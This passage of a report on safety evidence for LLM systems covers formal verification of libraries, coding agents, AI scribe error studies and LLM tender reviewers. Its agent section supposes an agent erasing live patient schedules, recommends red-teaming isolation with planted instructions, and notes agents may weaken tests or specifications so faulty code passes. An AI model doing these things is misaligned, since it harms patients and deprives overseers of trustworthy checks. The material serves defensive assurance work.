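A much larger project deals with compiled programs, the machine instructions that a computer runs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The researchers based the specification for each library on existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds inputs to one entry point of the library and checks for a crash. They turned each test into a general statement that the program finishes normally for every input. Claude then wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose small central program, the kernel, checks every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. Nobody could read that much,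 so trust in the proofs depends on the kernel and on the statements proved.

According to OpenNET, the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow that certain inputs could trigger in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is good evidence that proof can catch bugs that even very extensive testing misses. It may also catch bugs that LLM reviewers miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how formal verification exposed bugs in the company's blockchain software that leading models had missed in its trials.

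EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into the code. They apply to programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how the Linux operating system behaves. The libraries may still have other bugs, and in some cases Claude had to patch the code before it could prove anything.

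Within these bounds, the result is stronger than any number of successful tests. But most of the proofs concern crashes, and a library can return a wrong answer without crashing. OpenNET also mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to its published format, which comes closer to showing that the code functions correctly.

### What a proof needs before it supports a safety claim

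A proof establishes a relation between a program and a statement. To get from there to the claim that a product avoids a hazard, the assurance case needs four premises:

- The specification captures the hazard: any program that meets the specification avoids the hazard.
- The checker is sound: it accepts a proof only if the program really meets the specification.
- The checked code is the shipped code: the product contains exactly the program that the proof is about.
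- The environment matches: the hardware, operating system, inputs and users behave as the proof assumes.

Together they support the claim, and if any one fails, a valid proof may be useless. The proof for the dispenser might assume that the clock is accurate. If a flat battery resets the clock, the program could count 168 hours from the wrong moment and release a dose early without breaking its specification.

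The checker's soundness is usually the easiest claim to support. A kernel such as Rocq's is small, many people have examined it, and it rejects invalid proofs whether they result from mistakes or attempts to cheat. FORGE's soundness needs more justification because no kernel checks its translators' work.

Engineers can support the third premise by comparing a digital fingerprint of the program they verified with that of the installed one. If a library needed a patch, the proof applies only to products that include the patch. Proofs about source code also depend on the compiler, which may introduce errors. Anthropic avoided this problem by verifying compiled programs, but those programs were compiled for RISC-V processors. Most deployed software runs on other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that the more common x86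 design is harder to model. Leip's team has published a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux.

The specification is now often the weakest part of the verification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the main difficulty is now choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that "formally verified" can mean many different things and that systems described this way can still have bugs. An assurance case should therefore state exactly what was proved.

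An invented dosing function shows how a specification can fail to rule out a hazard. A children's ward gives a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 milligrams. The specification reads: "For every weight from 2 to 150, return 15 times the weight or 1,000, whichever is smaller." An LLM writes the function, and a proof assistant confirms that it meets the specification.

The specification omits the requirement that the weight be in kilograms. A nurse weighs a child on a scale set to pounds and enters 44. The child weighs 20 kilograms and should get 300 milligrams, but the function returns 660. The proof is valid, and the function met its specification. Neither the upper limit nor the permitted range catches the error, because 660 is below 1,000 and 44 is also a plausible weight in kilograms. Tests derived from the specification would also pass.

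The engineers can require a value labelled as kilograms, so that the compiler rejects an unlabelled number. This prevents confusion between parts of the program, but the software still has to attach the label to whatever number the nurse types. The ward could connect the scale directly to the software, or the screen could display the unit and ask for confirmation when the weight is unusual for the child's age. The proof does not cover the remaining hazard, so the assurance case also needs evidence from nurses using the screen. To find hazards that the specification omits, someone who knows the ward should compare it with an independently written list of hazards.

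### Agents that run commands

Much of the argument so far relies on a delay between writing code and running it. A coding agent shortens or removes that delay. It is an LLM application that reads files, runs commands, installs software and responds to the results until it finishes a task. Its final program may go through every check described above, but some of the agent's earlier actions will already have taken effect.

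Suppose an agent is fixing the dispenser's program and runs a script to set up test data. The script reads the live server's password from a settings file and erases real patients' schedules. The agent then finishes the fix, which passes its tests and is even proved to meet its specification. Patients still miss their medicine, even though all the evidence about the program is sound.

Whether anyone can check an action in time depends on the action:

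| Agent's action | When it takes effect | Evidence the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a separate copy of the code | When someone merges the change | Tests, analysis, review or proof of the change |
| Installs a software package | Often at once, since a package can run code during installation | A list of approved packages, and tests of the isolated environment |
| Changes a live database | At once | Proof that the agent's account lacks access, or a tested way to restore the data |
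| Sends data to an outside server | At once, and nobody can recall the data | Tests that the network blocks the connection |

The evidence therefore has to cover permissions, isolation and recovery. Engineers can test permissions by logging in with the agent's account and trying the forbidden actions. They can test isolation by having testers try to reach the live systems from the agent's environment, including by planting instructions in a file or web page for the agent to read. They can test recovery by deleting a copy of the database and timing the restore. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, and backups don't prevent or undo data leaks.

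A command is also text before it runs, so a person or a filter like those Yang tested can check it first. But the reviewer also has to know the state of the system, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. An agent may propose hundreds of commands a day, and given the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, people may not read each one.

An agent that can edit the tests or the specification may also weaken them to make a faulty program pass, instead of fixing the fault. The dispenser's engineers should therefore keep the 168-hour rule, the tests and the verification tools where the agent cannot alter them, and run the final checks on a separate machine.

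## Clinical notes: measured error rates and the clinician's signature

Nobody can prove that a clinical note is correct, because there is no precise specification to check it against and somebody has to decide which parts of the conversation matter. Safety arguments for AI note-taking therefore tend to rely on the clinician who reads and signs the draft.

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes the usual steps. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker, and an LLM turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews the draft, and the approved version goes into the patient's record.

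Both speech recognition and the LLM can introduce errors. In one test, speech recognition software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Such software also often misrecognises or drops "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. The LLM can then omit or distort facts that were correct in the transcript.

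The main hazards are that a later reader relies on a finding nobody made, never learns something the patient disclosed, or acts on wrong medication details. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of all three in the output of commercial scribes. Two products reported physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One note recorded a prescription but not the patient's answer to the question about allergies. Another recorded half the intended dose of paracetamol, and a third replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

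### The clinical safety case in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to suppliers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a supplier must manage clinical risks from design to delivery, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, and a hospital or practice must then assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. The supplier may know how often its AI scribe gets a dose wrong, but only the hospital knows whether its clinics are noisy or its doctors sign notes at the end of the day.

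Each side writes a clinical safety case. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) write in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* that the argument in such a case is usually based on the risks rather than on conformance to a technical standard. They add that what counts as acceptably safe is usually negotiated, so a more modest aim is to make the risks explicit.

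The hazard log supports the case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires it to follow each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with a record of every update. An invented log for a scribe might include these entries:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Possible harm | Control | Evidence for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note reports an examination that never took place | The LLM rewrites the patient's own description as a finding | A colleague wrongly rules out a disease | The software removes the examination section after telephone calls | Tests on recorded telephone consultations |
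| The note omits a penicillin allergy | Speech recognition drops a short answer | A colleague prescribes penicillin | The doctor must fill in the allergy field before signing | A count of wrong or careless entries |
| The note gives the wrong dose | The LLM confuses two numbers | The patient takes too much | The software compares the dose with the prescription | Tests with planted errors |

A real log would also rate the likelihood and severity of each hazard and name the person responsible for it.

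The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before LLM scribes existed. NHS England is reviewing them, and its 2025 focus groups identified AI governance and monitoring after release among the gaps. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Health bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. However, NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that meeting the standard is legally required. The law now allows binding standards for both health bodies and IT suppliers, and NHS England says future versions are likely to use these powers.

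The MHRA, the British medical devices regulator, does not class a scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). A product that saves notes without review and orders tests by itself is a medical device. A scribe that only summarises also counts as one if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do more than transcribe, because they select what is important enough to include. It expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints from doctors and patient advocates that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

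The NHS safety standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health*, whose third version appeared on 29 July 2026, tells organisations to complete the DCB0160 documents and obtain the supplier's safety case. They should also ask for evidence on the rate of errors and omissions, audit notes regularly, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and ensure that users approve every output before anyone acts on it. These requirements also apply to pilots. Suppliers on NHS England's register certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Fox and colleagues point out that organisations have to obtain an error rate but have no standard for producing one.

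### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians spoke to actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a collection of simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40, most of which included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

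Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a known type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the note and the transcript, and were told to reject it if rejection was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. Because different searches could find the same error, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

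The two largest groups of findings concerned allergies and medication (111) and invented names and sexes (93). In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would often supply such details in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates reduces the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

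The share also varied with the material, from 43.4% for the consultations with actors to 13.5% for one small group that the researchers wrote, so a hospital can't assume that 31.3% applies to its own clinics. The census also doesn't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors, because it included no notes written by doctors.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results. One, an author of the paper, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But the samples also contained 13 possible errors that the LLMs had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. Either the LLMs rejected many real errors, or the clinicians tended to accept whatever they were shown.

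The study took place at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools and so has an interest in finding that buyers need better evaluation. The researchers used none of Composo's products in the measurements, and they released their prompts and verified findings. They did not release the scribes' notes or name the scribe products, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot check each scribe's figure.

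### The same notes under a different instruction

To measure how much the result depended on the method, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again. The evidence and settings stayed the same, but the new instruction was to keep any finding a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
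|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction made Claude Opus 5 accept more than eight times as many errors. The increase was especially large for text under the wrong heading, which a reviewer can easily excuse but would usually want to move. The three LLMs together accepted 4.3% of these cases under the original instruction, and Claude Opus 5 accepted 88.5% under the new one.

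Neither instruction produces the true error rate. The original one suits a buyer who wants a list of errors that are hard to dispute, and the new one is closer to an informal read before signing. Suppose a hospital accepts the notes only if fewer than half contain an error. Given the same instruction, these notes would pass with Claude Opus 5 as the reviewer and fail with GPT-5.5. The hospital therefore has to specify the reviewer, the instruction and the severity of error that counts before testing. If a supplier reports that its error rate has halved since last year, the hospital also needs to know whether the supplier changed how it measures errors.

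### Errors per note and errors per sentence

Asgari and colleagues (2025) reported rates that appear much lower. Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from notes written by an LLM. They found hallucinations, meaning information absent from the source, in 1.47% of the note sentences, and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Fox and colleagues point out that this study also has commercial ties, in this case to a vendor.

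A rate per sentence can't be compared directly with a rate per note, because a note has many sentences. Suppose each note has 25. A hundred notes then contain 2,500 sentences, about 37 of them with a hallucination. If every hallucination is in a different note, 37% of the notes have one. If they occur in groups of five, only about 7% do. If each sentence has the same independent chance of containing one, the share of notes affected is

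1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%.

The agreement with the census is a coincidence. The census also counted omissions and other errors, and it used different notes, different reviewers and a different standard.

The two rates from Asgari and colleagues can't be compared directly either, because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and a transcript is usually much longer than the note. If the transcript has 150 sentences, 3.45% is about five omissions per consultation, compared with 0.37 hallucinations. Omissions would be about 14 times as common as hallucinations, although the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. According to O'Kane and colleagues, 44% of the hallucinations but only 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm. Even so, with these invented lengths, major omissions would outnumber major hallucinations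 by about five to one. For a safety case, the supplier should report how many notes contain at least one serious error of each kind.

### Omissions and LLM judges

Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, but only 23% of the findings in the census. The strict instruction probably explains much of the difference, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact did not matter. The LLMs accepted 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and 6.1% of the proposed omissions.

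Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge can find omissions. They paired each note with a copy in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. A judge that guessed would score the flawed copy lower half the time. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, counting ties as half, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions.

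Omissions are harder to detect in a hospital, which has no complete version of the note to compare with. The design that detected the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge can check a false sentence against the transcript but has nothing to look up when a sentence is missing. Rewording the prompt, taking repeated votes and optimising the prompt automatically made little difference.

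The remedy they propose is to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. They tried it in two forms:

- A series of separate LLM calls flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. It also named the missing fact.
- A single prompt, with more room for the model to reason, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

Both forms still miss most omissions. If 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the single prompt would flag about 55 of them, miss 95, and wrongly flag 53 complete notes. The test may also favour the remedy, because the researchers built their pairs by listing facts from the transcripts. A simpler fact-checking method with different prompts ranked pairs about equally well, so this bias is less likely to fully explain the remedy's results.

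The weakness also varies between judges. A model from Google's Gemini family, using one of the ordinary designs, detected about 20% of omissions while flagging fewer than 4% of complete notes, although it also had more room to reason. Before citing a clean report from an LLM judge, a deployer should therefore test that judge on notes with known facts removed, because correcting the judge's count for its errors requires a measured miss rate.

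### Reports from doctors who use scribes

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a different source of evidence, the comments that physicians at a large American hospital system sent through a scribe's app. The data covered 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians, but only 467 of the consultations had a written comment. The comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

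After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, 390 remained. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for reducing a dose gradually. The next largest concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often.

The physicians' comments can't be used to calculate a meaningful medication error rate. Dividing 72 by 50,123 gives 0.14%, which would look excellent in a safety case, but 415 physicians never commented, and doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Like the Reddit posts about chatbots, the comments can reveal hazards to add to the log but not how common they are. To measure how common they are, the hospital has to examine a random sample of notes.

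### What the signature depends on

The usual argument for a scribe's safety is that a clinician signs every note. That argument depends on the clinician reading the draft, remembering the consultation, noticing what is missing and having time to do so.

Doctors do read and correct many drafts. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues review, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some doctors in Dai and colleagues' survey complained of extensive editing. But people may read less carefully when the draft is usually right. NHS England lists overreliance among the risks of scribes, and Fox and colleagues cite an MHRA workshop at which participants described clinicians checking less as a product proved reliable. A more accurate scribe could therefore make each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed.

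The clinician's main advantage over any later reader is memory. A doctor who has just finished a telephone call knows that she did not physically examine the patient. She can often check the draft while the consultation is fresh in her mind, since in one comparison the draft for a 15-minute consultation was ready within about a minute. But a doctor who signs twenty notes in the evening may not remember whether the ninth patient's pain began on Monday or Tuesday, or whether a mumbled answer meant yes or no. The transcript or recording could settle such questions, but some products delete them. A hospital could test whether delay makes doctors miss more errors by recording when they sign and comparing the errors in notes signed at once with those in notes signed hours later.

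The evidence on omissions is less reassuring. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. Unlike the LLM judges, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of either kind. They had no consultation to remember, so doctors may do better when reviewing their own clinical notes. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict.

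Careful review also takes time. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues describe, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which adds up to nearly two hours for 25 patients a day. Many studies report that scribes save time overall, but most had no control group. A trial of two products found only modest changes, and only one product did better than usual care. Several studies found that notes became longer, which gives the doctor more to read. A hospital may therefore count the same minutes twice, as time saved in its business plan and as time for careful review in its safety case.

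How much the signature protects patients depends heavily on which of these results applies. Suppose 30 notes in 100 contain one error each. If doctors catch a quarter to a third of the errors, 20 to 23 signed notes will still contain one. If they catch as many as the reviewers of the speech recognition notes did, about four will. Fox and colleagues did not measure what a signing clinician would catch, so their census can't show which result applies. A hospital could measure this by planting errors, as in code review, in draft notes from simulated consultations during a normal clinic.

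The hospital can also make the review easier. Fox and colleagues suggest reading certain parts of a note most closely: allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans that the note may record as already carried out. The software could display these items separately and require an answer for each, though doctors may learn to click through them. Some hazards can be controlled without relying on doctors to spot errors, for example if the software removes the examination section after a telephone call. MHRA tells manufacturers to reduce risks by design first. A banner with an instruction to check the note carefully is a warning, which MHRA calls the lowest level of risk reduction.

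### Notes and advice

A clinician's approval is a weaker safeguard when the LLM gives advice, because the clinician has no conversation to check it against. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested the open LLM GPT-OSS-120B on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to identify any problem with each patient's medicines and propose what to do about it. An experienced clinician judged its answers.

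The model's output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not, and these figures alone would look good in a safety case. However, it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it also proposed the right action in only 71 of those 121. The researchers deliberately included many complicated patients, so the 46.9% figure does not apply to the general population.

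Of the 178 failures in the study, only 25 were factual errors, such as a wrong belief about what a brand of tablet contains. The other 153 came from applying medical knowledge badly to the patient or the health service. For example, the model recommended restarting four heart medicines for a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier. In another case, it treated 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplicate prescription, although the patient needed both for a 3.75 mg dose. A scribe that recorded either prescription accurately would have made no error. Someone checking the advice has to know why a patient stopped a medicine, and the records in the study contained no free-text notes that might have explained it.

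The clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm. Another 7.5% could have caused moderate harm, and one failure could have caused severe harm.

The study also contains evidence that seeing an answer influences the person who checks it. The clinician saw the model's output while reviewing each patient and agreed with it 95.7% of the time on whether there was a problem. But when the researchers reran the model, it often gave the opposite answer, especially on patients it had first cleared. From these inconsistencies, they calculated that the expected agreement was only about 87.8%. They attribute at least the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The estimate is indirect and concerns a single clinician.

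A hospital could reduce anchoring by having a pharmacist review a sample of patients before seeing the model's advice. A doctor who uses a scribe already has an independent view of the consultation from taking part in it. If the scribe starts to suggest treatments, having taken part no longer gives the doctor an independent check on the output, and the hospital needs new evidence about the quality of the advice. Under the MHRA guidance, such a product is also a medical device.

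## Decisions with no agreed right answer: comparison with current practice

A score for a bid in a public tender, unlike a clinical note, has no record to check it against. Two officials may give the same bid a four and a three out of five for value for money, both with good reasons. Organisations that use LLMs for such decisions therefore tend to claim that the new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance.

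Medical researchers test such claims in non-inferiority trials, for example when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the existing one and only has to work about as well. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives the condition as C − T < M, where C is the benefit of the existing treatment, T is the benefit of the new one and M is the margin. For errors, where a lower figure is better, the order is reversed:

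error rate of the new arrangement − error rate of the old arrangement < M.

The trial shows non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below M. Suppose officials wrongly reject 4.0% of valid bids, the new arrangement rejects 4.2%, and the margin M is 1 percentage point. If the interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +1.8 points, the trial has found no significant difference, but it hasn't shown non-inferiority, because the true rise could be 1.8 points. A larger trial with an interval from −0.3 to +0.7 points would show it.

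### What the comparison needs

Matching current practice counts in an LLM's favour only if current practice is itself good enough. According to *Through the looking glass*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries that when a trial without a placebo group finds no difference between two treatments, neither may be better than a placebo. Similarly, if officials' scores were little better than drawing lots, an LLM could match them and still be of little use.

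The margin needs a justification, and *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes one method that the FDA recommends. Researchers estimate the existing treatment's benefit over placebo from earlier trials, take the cautious end of that estimate, and typically require the new treatment to keep at least half of it. If the cautious estimate is that the existing treatment helps 20 more patients in 100 than a placebo, the margin is at most 10 in 100. Nobody has run placebo trials of tender evaluation, so a public body has to justify its margin another way, such as by how many wrongly lost contracts it would accept.

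The measure must be able to detect a worse arrangement if there is one, a property trial designers call assay sensitivity. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis* mentions supporting it by adding a third group that receives a clearly inferior treatment and seeing whether the trial detects the difference.

Finally, the cases used to test the application must be comparable with those used to set the baseline. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% over six. A margin based on the first figure would be wrong for a six-month trial. Similarly, officials' consistency on routine tenders is a poor baseline for complicated ones.

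### GPT-4o as one of two tender reviewers

The case study by Lee and colleagues at CSIRO concerns a government pilot. Traditionally, two officials score each tender independently and settle differences by discussion or through a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of them. It receives the tender, the policy documents and the scoring rubric, and gives the remaining official a structured assessment with reasons. The developers chose not to train it on past tenders, because it might have agreed with officials partly by copying their earlier decisions.

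The assurance case has these parts:

- Claim: The new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the human-only process.
- Comparative argument: Inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and GPT-4o, a difference of −0.2 percentage points.
- Threshold argument: The inconsistency that remains with GPT-4o is below an acceptance threshold of 5%, with 95% confidence.
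- Evidence: Both kinds of pair independently scored 200 synthetic tenders under the same protocol. The researchers measured agreement, fairness and the quality of the justifications, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI-based review "can be safely adopted" alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement for it. But their argument includes figures only for inconsistency, so the reader has to take the claim about fairness on trust.

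*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier CSIRO paper with some of the same authors, reports less favourable results from a similar workflow. Agreement between a human and the AI was moderate and generally lower than agreement between two humans, with the gaps concentrated in particular criteria. There was also a mild shift in scores that might favour large vendors. *MARIA* gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the two papers conflict.

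### Two tests with the same 5%

Lee and colleagues define marginal risk as the difference between the two processes and require it to be no more than 5%. In their calculation, however, they compare this limit with 2.8%, the inconsistency rate of the human-AI pairs. Limiting a rate is a different test from limiting how much it rises, and the two tests can give opposite results. The first row of the table below uses the study's figures, and the other rows are invented. For simplicity, the table ignores uncertainty.

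| Human pairs | Human-AI pairs | Rate below 5%? | Rise below 5 points? | Rise below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 2.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0% | 4.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.0% | 7.5% | No | Yes | No |
| 6.0% | 5.5% | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, inconsistency more than quadruples and still passes the test the researchers applied. The test they defined is hardly stricter, because with a baseline of 3%, a margin of five points would let inconsistency rise to almost 8%. They give no reason for choosing 5%.

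They also don't define inconsistency. It could be the share of tenders on which two reviewers differ by more than some amount, or the average gap between their scores. The 2.8% can't come from a simple count of tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which isn't a whole number. The word "averaged" suggests a mean over several criteria or several pairs of reviewers.

The claim of 95% confidence depends on the definition. If 2.8% were a share of 200 independent cases, its 95% interval would be about 1.3% to 6.1%, which includes the 5% threshold. If the two rates came from separate samples of 200, the interval for their difference would be about −3.5 to +3.1 points, which would satisfy a margin of five points but not a margin of one. An average gap between scores could have a much narrower interval. Lee and colleagues report no interval, so a reviewer of the case should ask for the definition and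 the raw scores before accepting either argument.

### Agreement and shared errors

Even a precise measure of inconsistency reveals only how often reviewers differ. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly judges 10% of bids, each verdict is either "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and a third reviewer is called in when they disagree. The result for 1,000 bids depends on how far their errors coincide:

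| Relation between the two reviewers' errors | Bids sent to the third reviewer | Bids on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 180 | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 90 | 55 |
| Identical | 0 | 100 |

Inconsistency falls from 18% to zero while unnoticed errors increase tenfold. A lower inconsistency rate after GPT-4o joins could therefore mean better reviewing, or that GPT-4o and the official both favour polished prose. Two officials from the same office may share even more habits. The tender study compared the reviewers only with each other, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

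Some agreement also arises by chance. If two reviewers each pass 95% of bids for unrelated reasons, they agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa, for which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed agreement of 97% then gives a kappa of only 0.68. Jo notes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that item difficulty can also push agreement above the chance figure. Item difficulty explained part of the overlap between Yang's LLM judges.

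The choice of test cases therefore affects the result. Synthetic tenders written from a scoring rubric may contain few of the bids that divide experienced officials, such as an unusual technical solution or a strong offer with a badly written annex. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an overall agreement figure can hide disagreement on particular items. When three people scored a collection of code summaries, agreement was between 0.50 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 3% to 12% of summaries that all three scored differently, it was about zero or lower. Some of that drop is automatic, since the researchers picked those summaries for their disagreement, but an average over the whole collection would hide them.

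He and colleagues also found that earlier studies often compared LLMs and humans unfairly. These studies compared an LLM with the median of several human ratings, but compared the humans with one another. A median smooths out individual quirks, so the LLM had the easier target. When the researchers instead compared each person with the median of the others, the best LLM judges from three earlier studies all scored below the human baseline overall.

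### A test for replacing one reviewer

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-inferiority test for almost exactly the change made in the tender pilot. The software draws three human ratings for each item and measures their agreement, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's rating and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The LLM passes if, in about 95% of the resamples, replacing a person with the LLM lowers agreement by less than a set margin. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If three people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56.

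Across 20 collections of human ratings and 18 models, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Results depended most on the task. All 11 models passed on one collection of text ratings, but none passed on another about persuasion. Human agreement on the persuasion ratings was 0.31, and replacing one person with an LLM reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.18. A public body therefore can't infer from results on another task that an LLM can replace its tender reviewers.

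One of the collections consists of labelled photographs with known right answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether agreement tracked correctness. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but recognising a photograph is a task people get right 94% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the LLM limits every test of this kind.

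They also found a new form of the FDA's concern. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, because the margin grows with human disagreement. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Their method needs at least three human ratings per item, so a tender office with two reviewers would need a third for the trial.

### "Nobody showed that the old way was right"

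Defenders of the comparative approach can reply that organisations have never had to prove that current practice is correct. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations accept existing processes because these follow established norms and have not failed badly, and that they rarely measure how inconsistent or biased the processes are. The right answer may be unknowable, too costly to establish, or apparent only years later, for example when a supplier commits fraud. The organisation may also prefer not to collect it. Requiring proof of correctness from an LLM but not from officials could keep current practice in place even if it is worse.

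This is a good reply to anyone who wants absolute proof before any change, but it doesn't show that a system no worse than current practice is safe. Lee and colleagues don't argue for their comparator because, they say, procurement policy has already accepted the human process. That acceptance gives the process authority, but it isn't evidence of how often good bids lose. Officials may also have accepted the process because two accountable people looked at every bid.

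Matching current practice is a poor standard if that practice is unfair. If officials have tended to favour firms they know, an LLM that agrees with them closely will favour the same firms. An unchanged average can also hide a shift of errors from one group to another. With the shift towards large vendors in *MARIA*, for example, small firms could lose more contracts while the overall inconsistency rate stayed the same. The case should therefore compare results for small and large bidders separately.

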